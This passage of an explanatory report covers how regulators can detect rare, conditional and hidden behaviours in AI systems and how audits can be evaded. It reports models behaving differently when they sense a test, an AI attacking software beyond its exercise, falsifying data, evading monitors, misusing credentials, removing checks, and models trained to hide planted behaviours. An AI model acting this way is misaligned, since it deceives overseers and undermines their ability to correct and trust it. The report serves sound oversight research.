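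They tested the forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were.

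Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten, did so 72% of the time.

But the forecasts could be very wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so such an error might mean forecasting one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, which would matter little in most deployments. A regulator should still treat a single forecast as a rough warning.

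The highest elicitation probability also isn't the whole risk. If each of $N$ queries gets one answer, then

$$P(\text{at least one event})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a behaviour, a million queries have a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, even though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

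Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of an edited system prompt. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate how badly its model might behave under the worst of its customers' prompts. But a choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what a system does when it can act freely.

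Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest elicitation probability as a live measure of how close a system is to an unwanted behaviour. This measure could also help detect changes in behaviour. If an update raised a query's elicitation probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, a tester with access to the relevant log probabilities could see the rise before any harmful answer appeared. Jones and colleagues did not test this on successive versions of a system.

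Limited access is the main obstacle. The tester needs the probability that the model will write a sentence the tester chooses, but even the endpoints that return log probabilities usually give them only for the few most likely tokens, which are unlikely to include the words of a harmful answer that the model almost never writes. Repeated sampling works through any endpoint, and in a trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku it correctly predicted 75% of the time that the highest elicitation probability would pass 0.5. However, with 100 answers per query, the tester can't distinguish one chance in 10,000 from one in a billion, and so loses much of the information about near misses.

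### Making rare answers common

Importance sampling, an older technique, makes the event more common during the test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that $P$ is the normal distribution of outputs and $Q$ is a distorted one in which the behaviour is frequent. The tester draws from $Q$ and gives each event a weight equal to its probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$:

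$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{y_i\text{ is an event}\}$$

Suppose 50 of 100 answers drawn from a distorted distribution show the rare behaviour, and each of those 50 is 5,000 times less likely under the normal distribution. The estimated rate of the behaviour is then $50/(100\times 5{,}000)$, or 1 in 10,000. Counting cases among normal answers would take tens of thousands of answers to give a usable estimate.

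Much of the recent work on rare behaviours in language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton chose a target token and asked how often a random input would make it the model's most likely output. Their three models were small enough, at one to four layers, that they could establish the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. The rates ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. Even the most common targets had no more than an even chance of appearing at least once in that many random inputs.

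Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to search for inputs that favoured the target token. They also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region that would produce the token. This can give an estimate even if nobody finds an input that triggers the output. Both methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. A later method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also works on internal activity and avoids some of the heavy computation, but the ranking of methods depends on how one measures the computation used.

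Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They make a model less safe by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, then weight the results to correct for the shift. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. The match is therefore good evidence that the method works for rates around 1 in 10,000 and above, but little evidence that it works for the much smaller rates they also report.

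Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a technique from statistical physics that can work without the weights. They studied how often a small model that writes children's stories would produce very hard-to-read text. Their program starts with a completed story, cuts it at some point, has the model write a new ending, and is more likely to keep the new version if it is harder to read. A statistical correction then removes the effect of this preference.

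Using about 400 million generated tokens for each method, Dorman and colleagues estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach. They warn that the estimates for the rarest outputs might still change substantially with more computation. Their method also needs a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the behaviour. Reading difficulty provides such a score, but many harmful acts don't. An AI agent either attacks a website or doesn't, so researchers would have to invent and check a score for how close it came to attacking.

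*PosteriorBench*, published in November 2026, is the most demanding comparison of such methods so far. Xun and colleagues, most of whom work at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, drew a billion answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million to each of 20 questions from real users. This let them measure how often each behaviour occurred and see what real examples looked like. The 21 tasks use harmless behaviours, such as swearing, switching to Chinese or mentioning goblins, as stand-ins for bad ones, at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Each method had to build a sampler that produced the behaviour at least 10% of the time, with examples resembling the real ones.

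No method produced realistic examples with little computation. Special system prompts and shifts in internal activity needed little, but their examples differed greatly from real ones, and more computation hardly helped after about 100,000 runs of the model. Shifting internal activity worked on 12 tasks, including all those on swearing, and failed on the other nine, including all those on goblins. Training the model on real examples gave better results after about a million runs, but finding enough real examples takes the computation that these methods are meant to avoid.

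The samplers were also poor at estimating rates. The best prompt-based ones were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Training on genuine examples reduced the typical error to a factor of about four at the largest budget, roughly four million runs. Most of the inaccurate estimates were too low, because they left out forms of the behaviour that the sampler rarely produced. At the rates in this benchmark, a tester with that budget would get a more accurate estimate by counting how often the behaviour occurs in four million ordinary answers. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester would expect to see 40 events, and the estimate would typically be within about 16% of the true rate.

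Importance sampling may still be worthwhile for behaviours too rare to count, but the tester then has no true rate to check the estimate against. A high estimate is a good reason to investigate, though a low one is weak evidence of safety.

### When test questions differ from real ones

All these calculations concern the inputs that the tester chose. How much the tester can conclude about the system's behaviour with real users depends on the tester's access and on how closely the chosen inputs resemble those of real users.

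| Method | Access needed | What fails if real inputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Counting events | Black-box | The rate in the test is not the rate in use |
| Tail forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Log probabilities for a chosen output, or many black-box samples per query | The riskiest real queries need not lie on the line fitted to the test queries |
| Rare-token estimates (Wu and Hilton) | White-box, with a formula for the inputs | The formula does not describe what people write |
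| Weighted samples (Angell and colleagues) | White-box | The estimate for one wording does not carry over to others |
| Biased rewriting (Dorman and colleagues) | Black-box, if the endpoint will continue a partly written answer | A result for one prompt does not carry over to others |
| *PosteriorBench* samplers | Log probabilities for whole answers; white-box for some methods | The same, since each task uses one fixed question |

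The size of the problem can be expressed exactly. Let $q_{\text{test}}(x)$ and $q_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the shares of input $x$ in the test and in real use, and suppose that no input is more than $K$ times as common in real use as in the test. Then

$$R_{\text{real}}=\sum_x \frac{q_{\text{real}}(x)}{q_{\text{test}}(x)}\,q_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(x)\le K\,R_{\text{test}}$$

where $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability of $x$ and each $R$ is an overall rate. If $K$ is 20, the 95% bound after 10,000 clean queries rises from 3 in 10,000 to 60 in 10,000. If real users send something that the test could never include, such as a trigger nobody thought of, $K$ is infinite and the clean test gives no bound at all.

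Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who used only the original could have sampled 100,000 answers, found none harmful, and reasonably concluded that the model was safe on that subject.

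Angell and colleagues also reliably predicted the worst risk among 70% of the reworded requests from the other 30%. They split the requests at random, so both groups had the same mix of subjects and styles. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. A regulator would need the provider's logs to do this. With live access, it could search the real traffic for events directly.

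Even a representative sample of requests goes out of date, because people looking for harmful answers reuse the wordings that work and can post them online. A query that made up one in a billion requests during the test may be common a week later.

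## Why behaviours that depend on a condition are missed

A tester who sends enough ordinary queries will eventually see a rare behaviour, because every query has some chance of producing it. But a conditional behaviour appears only when the input or its context has a particular feature, called the trigger. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice only in Tamil, a million good answers in English would be no evidence against the fault.

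### Rare and conditional behaviours compared

Let $q$ be the share of real requests that contain the trigger and $r$ the share of those requests that produce the behaviour. If the behaviour never appears without the trigger, its overall rate is $qr$. In a test, the relevant share is that of the test inputs, $q_{\text{test}}$, so for $n$ independent queries

$$P(\text{at least one event})=1-(1-q_{\text{test}}\,r)^n$$

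If no test input contains the trigger, $q_{\text{test}}$ is zero and so is the probability, however large $n$ is.

The table compares two invented chatbots that each misbehave in 1 of every 10,000 answers in real use. The first can misbehave on any request. The second misbehaves only when a request contains the trigger, which appears in 1 in 1,000 real requests, and it misbehaves in 10% of those cases.

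| | Rare behaviour | Conditional behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Events a day, at a billion requests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of detection with 30,000 queries, none containing the trigger | 95% | 0% |
| Chance of detection with 30,000 queries drawn at random from real requests | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of detection with 30 queries, all containing the trigger | 0.3% | 96% |

A conditional behaviour is very easy to find if the tester knows the trigger, but otherwise sending more queries of the same kind doesn't help.

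### Kinds of condition

Much conditional behaviour is deliberate and harmless. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to apply stricter limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18.

Unwanted behaviours that depend on a condition are easiest to study in models where researchers have planted them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, several of which depend on a condition.

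| Condition | Example | Origin of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Bad advice in Tamil but not in English | Invented |
| Topic | Scepticism about AI regulation when users discuss specific legislation | Planted in *AuditBench* |
| Date | A tax assistant that applies new rates from January 1 | Invented |
| User group | Only positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers, normal feedback for everyone else | Planted in *AuditBench* |
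| Length of conversation | Much more enthusiasm as the conversation goes on | Planted in *AuditBench* |
| Tools available | Failing to admit that the search tool is missing when a task needs it | OpenAI's own tests |
| Signs of a test | Less cheating when the prompt describes the task as a benchmark | A small experiment |

A regulator can vary such conditions systematically. Twenty languages, 50 topics, ten user groups, five conversation lengths and two tool settings make 100,000 combinations. Testing each combination with 30 conversations would require three million conversations, which would take about 17 days at two a second. This is feasible for a public authority, but adding one more condition with ten settings would extend the test to nearly six months, and it would still miss any condition that nobody had listed.

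The relevant condition can also be a small difference in the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source software outside the exercise, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who had used only the explicit wording would have estimated the rate at 0.4% instead of 12%.

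### Evaluation awareness

Behaviour that depends on signs of a test is particularly hard to detect, because the tester's own queries may contain those signs. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that this ability grows with each generation of models. The more capable ones detect synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction.

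The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest. They treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked, if it answers honestly. The scores also partly reflect writing style, since every model judged transcripts written by Claude to be more like real use.

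Researchers can also look for remarks about testing in a model's reasoning text. Anthropic found that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Li and colleagues. In tests for deception and sabotage, Apollo Research found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for all its testing. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs of one test, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

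More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and simulated the tools' replies. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

A third method examines the model's internal activity, which can show awareness of being tested that does not appear in the text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of turns in test conversations only the internal activity showed awareness, in 0.8% only the text did, and in 0.3% both did. The text therefore showed awareness in only about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of it. Many more turns were ambiguous, so the true proportion is uncertain, but a tester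 who sees only answers will probably underestimate how often a model recognises a test.

These figures don't show by themselves that a model hides bad behaviour, because a model can recognise a test and still act as it otherwise would. The most direct evidence comes from changing only the signs that the model is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If a regulator's prompts had the same effect, cheating would appear at about a fifth of its real rate.

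Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, but all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. Infobae adds that the match between test and real cases was approximate.

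Other results vary a lot between models and methods:

- **Suppressing awareness.** Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere. It also offers an innocent explanation: wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse.
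- **Telling models that someone is watching.** Researchers in India gave ten mostly older models a rule and told them that their answers either might or would not be monitored. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that obedience differed by between about 5 and 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The models only chose between two options in imagined dilemmas, so the results may not carry over to real work.
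- **Comparing many models.** A 2025 study by Sheshadri and others, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found that only 5 of 25 models showed a gap in compliance above 1%. The studies reviewed there used only English, so *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* repeats the comparison in five Indic languages.

Anthropic's assessments have also varied. In May 2026, Anthropic said that evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour. Its later report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the report barely indicates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that information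 a regulator can't correct a test result for the effect of awareness and can only trust it less.

### Why queries cannot certify absence

The case against treating a clean test as proof rests on these premises:

1. A monitoring programme sends a finite number of queries, and a language model accepts far more inputs than that. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about two quadrillion inputs of just three tokens. Trying each of them once, at two a second, would take 33 million years.
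2. A system can behave normally on every input in the test and differently on some other input.
3. The tester doesn't know every condition on which the behaviour might depend, so can't be sure that any query met the right one.

It follows that a clean result is compatible with a conditional behaviour, whatever the number of queries.

Models usually treat similar inputs similarly, so a harmful tendency often shows up on neighbouring questions too. A provider could therefore reasonably object that the second premise describes a possibility and not a likelihood. But the premise has experimental support, because researchers have trained language models with hidden triggers that survived later safety training. Theorists have also shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some triggers can't be found with any feasible number of queries. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that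 query-based methods are unreliable for detecting planted triggers.

The argument is a convincing reason not to certify that a behaviour is absent. Queries are still useful, because a regulator can report that it found no problem in 20 named languages. The argument also depends on the regulator having only queries about the behaviour itself, and several other methods could find a conditional behaviour or at least indicate that one may exist.

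### Detecting the update that introduced the behaviour

If an update introduced the behaviour, the regulator may not need to find the trigger. Further training usually alters weights throughout a model, so a change test can detect the update without any input that contains the trigger. Such tests are less reliable when the training is very light, and they may miss a condition that the provider adds through a filter or tool.

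A more basic failure occurs when the behaviour was already present in the reference. Suppose a chatbot flattered nurses, and only nurses, when the regulator approved it. If it still does so a year later, a comparison of the approved and current versions will find no difference, even if every test prompt comes from a nurse. Someone who read the answers might notice the flattery, but a test for change is not designed to detect it. The regulator has to examine the system directly to find behaviours of this kind.

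### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI system that questions another AI system, follows up suspicious answers and proposes what might be wrong. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, it can guess which condition triggers a behaviour, test that guess and refine it.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on their 56 models, which they had trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

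| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |

Without the helper model, the last three tools gave no improvement over ordinary chat. Agents often used them badly or not at all. With the helper, the tools could reveal a condition that ordinary questions missed. For instance, an agent with only ordinary chat rarely discovered that one model favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the helper made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried naming different employers and identified the favouritism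 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

These three tools work without access to the weights, but they require control over how the service formats a conversation, which a fixed, user-facing interface may not allow.

The agents' success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The hardest group had learned its behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. On this group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some behaviours are much harder to find than others. Ten independent attempts, each with a 22.2% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. But in one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent with ordinary chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, so repeating the same search would have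 been an inefficient way to find its behaviour.

A real regulator would face a harder task in one respect, because it wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the trial didn't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that had none. But a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might well do better.

OpenAI now audits its own models with agents that have large amounts of computing power. In December 2026, the company said these agents had found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user, Infobae reports. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often the problems occur in real use. An agent that finds nothing may not have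 tested the condition that triggers the behaviour.

### Inspecting a model's internals

With white-box access, an auditor can look for traces of a behaviour without triggering it. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. In the version of the anti-regulation model just described, it identified components related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy, and its success rose from 1 to 8 of 16 runs. With some query-based tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

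The overall results were modest. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but hardly helped when the models had learned it from example conversations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, made models confess to faults they didn't have and reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

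*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a different approach, in which an auditor lightly fine-tunes the model on a small, fixed set of examples. Hidden behaviours can then appear without their usual trigger, even if the examples don't closely match them. This is promising because the auditor doesn't have to guess the condition, but it has worked only in controlled settings, and nobody has yet properly compared it with other auditing methods.

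Behaviours that researchers plant in a model may be a poor guide to those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activity, so behaviours that develop gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find than planted ones. Inspecting the weights also can't reveal a condition set in the system prompt, a filter or a tool.

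### Looking for the behaviour in real traffic

Real requests contain every condition that users have met so far, including those no tester would think of. They lack the artificial signs of a test, and they can reveal a behaviour that was already present in the reference as readily as a new one. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour when it uses tools for outside customers, although no regulator runs these monitors.

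Examining a random sample of traffic works best when the condition is frequent and the behaviour is obvious. Suppose that a service answers a billion requests a day and one in 10 million contains a trigger that always produces the behaviour. The behaviour would occur 100 times a day, and a regulator that examined a random 1% of the traffic would expect to see it once a day. If the regulator's automated grader wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless answers, it would also produce about 100 false alarms a day.

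A monitor can miss the behaviour if the records don't reveal it. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI found that the reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. Both findings make a clean monitoring record less reassuring, though neither shows that Astra hides misbehaviour from the monitors in ordinary use.

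Traffic also does not show how a system will behave under a condition that has not yet arisen. If a tax assistant is going to apply the wrong rates from January 1, its December logs may look normal.

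## When the regulator is not shown what users get

Even a question that contains the right trigger can produce a misleading answer if the provider's service handles the regulator's requests differently from everyone else's. This problem is separate from conditional behaviour in the model, including a model's ability to recognise a test. It arises in the accounts, routing and filters around the model, so a regulator could inspect the weights thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The regulator measures $p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$, the distribution of answers it receives, but needs to know $p_{\text{user}}(y\mid x)$, the distribution that users receive for the same input.

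### Innocent differences

The system a regulator tests can differ from the one users get for ordinary reasons. A provider may run a separate endpoint for researchers, offer a different version in some countries, apply extra safeguards to certain accounts or release an update in stages. While OpenAI was rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, two testers could have reached different versions at the same time.

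*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give through the public chat interface with those they give through the API, the interface for developers. The researchers tested seven systems on nine sets of questions between March and May 2026. They sent each question to both interfaces within seconds, so an update between the two was unlikely to explain the results. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap in accuracy between the interfaces was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

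Wang and colleagues don't allege manipulation. Providers generally don't disclose which model version the chat interface uses, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API queries and changing the sampling and reasoning settings changed some results but didn't reliably close the gap. A regulator that tested only the API would therefore have judged a somewhat different product from the one most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) makes the same objection to API tests of chatbots' social effects, since the chat interface adds long conversations and memory.

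### Volkswagen and Meta

Volkswagen knew how regulators would test its cars. It sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised the standard published emissions test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the cars met the limits during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

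The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tested the cars only on treadmill-like machines. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads, as Daly and Krisher (2015) report in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*. Volkswagen at first blamed innocent technical problems. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, and pleaded guilty to three felony counts in 2017.

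Repeating the laboratory test more often would not have exposed the software. According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen presented one update to regulators as an improvement, but it made the cars turn off their emission controls sooner outside tests. The laboratory results would presumably have stayed within the limits. The EPA changed its approach in a letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), warning that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use, in addition to the standard test.

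The facts about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are more open to interpretation. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (Reuters, 2025) is based on internal company documents. According to these documents, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching its public library of advertisements to check how well it dealt with scams. Its staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Staff eventually went four days without finding any fraudulent advertisements, and Meta later used the approach in other countries.

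Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because the company also removed them from its platforms. He said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. He also disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

As Stone's reply suggests, this case differs from Volkswagen's because the deleted advertisements disappeared for everyone. But after the clean-up, a regulator could no longer use those searches to estimate how many scams remained elsewhere. A regulator would have the same problem if a chatbot provider corrected its answers only to the questions it knew the regulator would ask.

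### What a known test can establish

If a regulator audits an AI system with a finite set of questions that the provider knows, the provider could later serve a different system that gives the same answers to those questions. Repeating the audit would not detect the change. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a provider's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing the questions protects against such a switch better than choosing them at random.

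The theorem concerns measures of fairness between groups for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to grant a loan. Randomly chosen questions can still give an accurate estimate of how the system behaves during the audit, but they leave the provider free to change the system's answers to questions the auditor didn't ask.

A provider could also answer dishonestly during the audit itself. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that a regulator with only one official endpoint can't detect any manipulation that makes the answers meet the required standard, however many queries it sends. The proof assumes that the provider knows both the questions and the measure. This is pessimistic, but it is nearly true when a regulator announces its audit and uses a dedicated endpoint.

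Very few false answers may be enough to change an audit's result. Suppose an audit contains 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups. One altered decision changes a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two such changes could hide a gap that is one point over the limit.

### Ordinary accounts and a second source

The regulator can come closest to a road test by using the service unannounced, through ordinary accounts. It would need free and paid accounts in several countries, since innocent differences between versions could otherwise mislead it. Its questions should also resemble normal use, so that the provider cannot easily recognise them as a test. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to do this, but a regulator can use it only with a trusted copy of the model.

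Testing through ordinary accounts is slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours to stay within the providers' limits. At that rate, 400 questions take eight hours, but the 185,000 answers needed to detect a behaviour's rate doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about five months. An official endpoint can be much faster. The European Commission can also have logging of its access switched off, but the provider would still know which endpoint the Commission was using.

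A regulator can combine the two by running most of its test on the official endpoint and checking a sample of the answers against the public service. The comparison has to allow for innocent mismatches. If the two sources disagree in a share $e$ of cases when the provider is honest, and the provider alters a share $\gamma$ of the official answers, the expected share of mismatches for yes-or-no answers is

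$$\gamma(1-e)+(1-\gamma)e$$

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried such a comparison on a standard income dataset. Their method of matching the two sources was 94.2% accurate, so $e$ was 5.8%. Over 127 comparisons, an honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and one that altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19. In their trial, using 127 of 750 queries for comparisons gave a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

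The regulator has to estimate $e$ from independent sources, because a provider that supplied the figure could make suspicious mismatches look normal. This is difficult for chatbots, because the provider knows the most about the innocent differences between its endpoints and the regulator can't simply accept its account of them.

A mismatch is also weak evidence of intent, because it can come from error as well as deception. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the example of TikTok. During the 2024 European elections, researchers compared data from its official API with what the public could see and found marked differences, which they would have missed using the API alone.

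### Control queries

A regulator can also include questions whose correct answers it already knows. These control queries can catch a provider that alters answers without knowing which ones the regulator can check. Suppose that the provider alters $m$ of $n$ answers, that $k$ of the questions are controls, and that each control has a probability $q$ of looking like any other question to the provider. Then

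$$P(\text{detection})=1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

Suppose 20 of 400 queries are perfectly hidden controls, so $q=1$. If the provider alters two answers, each control has a 99.5% chance of staying unaltered. The chance that all 20 stay unaltered is $0.995^{20}$, or about 90%, so the detection rate is only about 10%. If the provider alters 40 answers, the detection rate is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

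| Altered answers out of 400 | 20 controls, all hidden | 20 controls, half recognised | 50 controls, all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| 40 | 88% | 64% | 99% |

Control queries are therefore effective for detecting widespread alteration but not for detecting the two altered answers that could decide a close case. To detect a change to only two answers with 95% probability, the regulator would need to know the correct answers to more than 300 of the 400 questions. This figure comes from an exact count because the formula is only approximate when controls make up so much of the test.

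The known answers can come from human experts or from earlier queries to the public service, but they must stay secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove that a provider that knows what the regulator expects can always appear both fair and honest. A control set based on a public dataset would therefore offer little protection.

### Hiding which answers count

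The weakness of control queries suggests another approach, which is to force a dishonest provider to alter many more answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, do this by hiding the real test inside a larger one:

1. The regulator and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint that would expose any later alteration.
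3. The regulator chooses a random subset and retrieves only those answers. It uses private information retrieval, a technique in which the provider's computer processes an encrypted request without learning which items it is returning.
4. The regulator calculates the result from the retrieved answers, including those to its control queries.

The provider also gains some protection, because the regulator sees no more answers than it would in an ordinary audit. With a database of one gibibyte (about a billion bytes), each retrieval request took about 0.12 seconds and used less than a megabyte of data, not counting the initial setup or the work of answering all the candidate questions.

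Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a provider would have to alter to hide half of the gap between two groups. In an ordinary audit, it could alter just enough to pass. In an oblivious audit, it doesn't know which answers will count, so it needs a safety margin. In the cases below, that meant removing the whole gap across the candidate set. This set was twice the size of the hidden subset, so the provider had to alter about four times as many answers as in an ordinary audit.

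| Decisions and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
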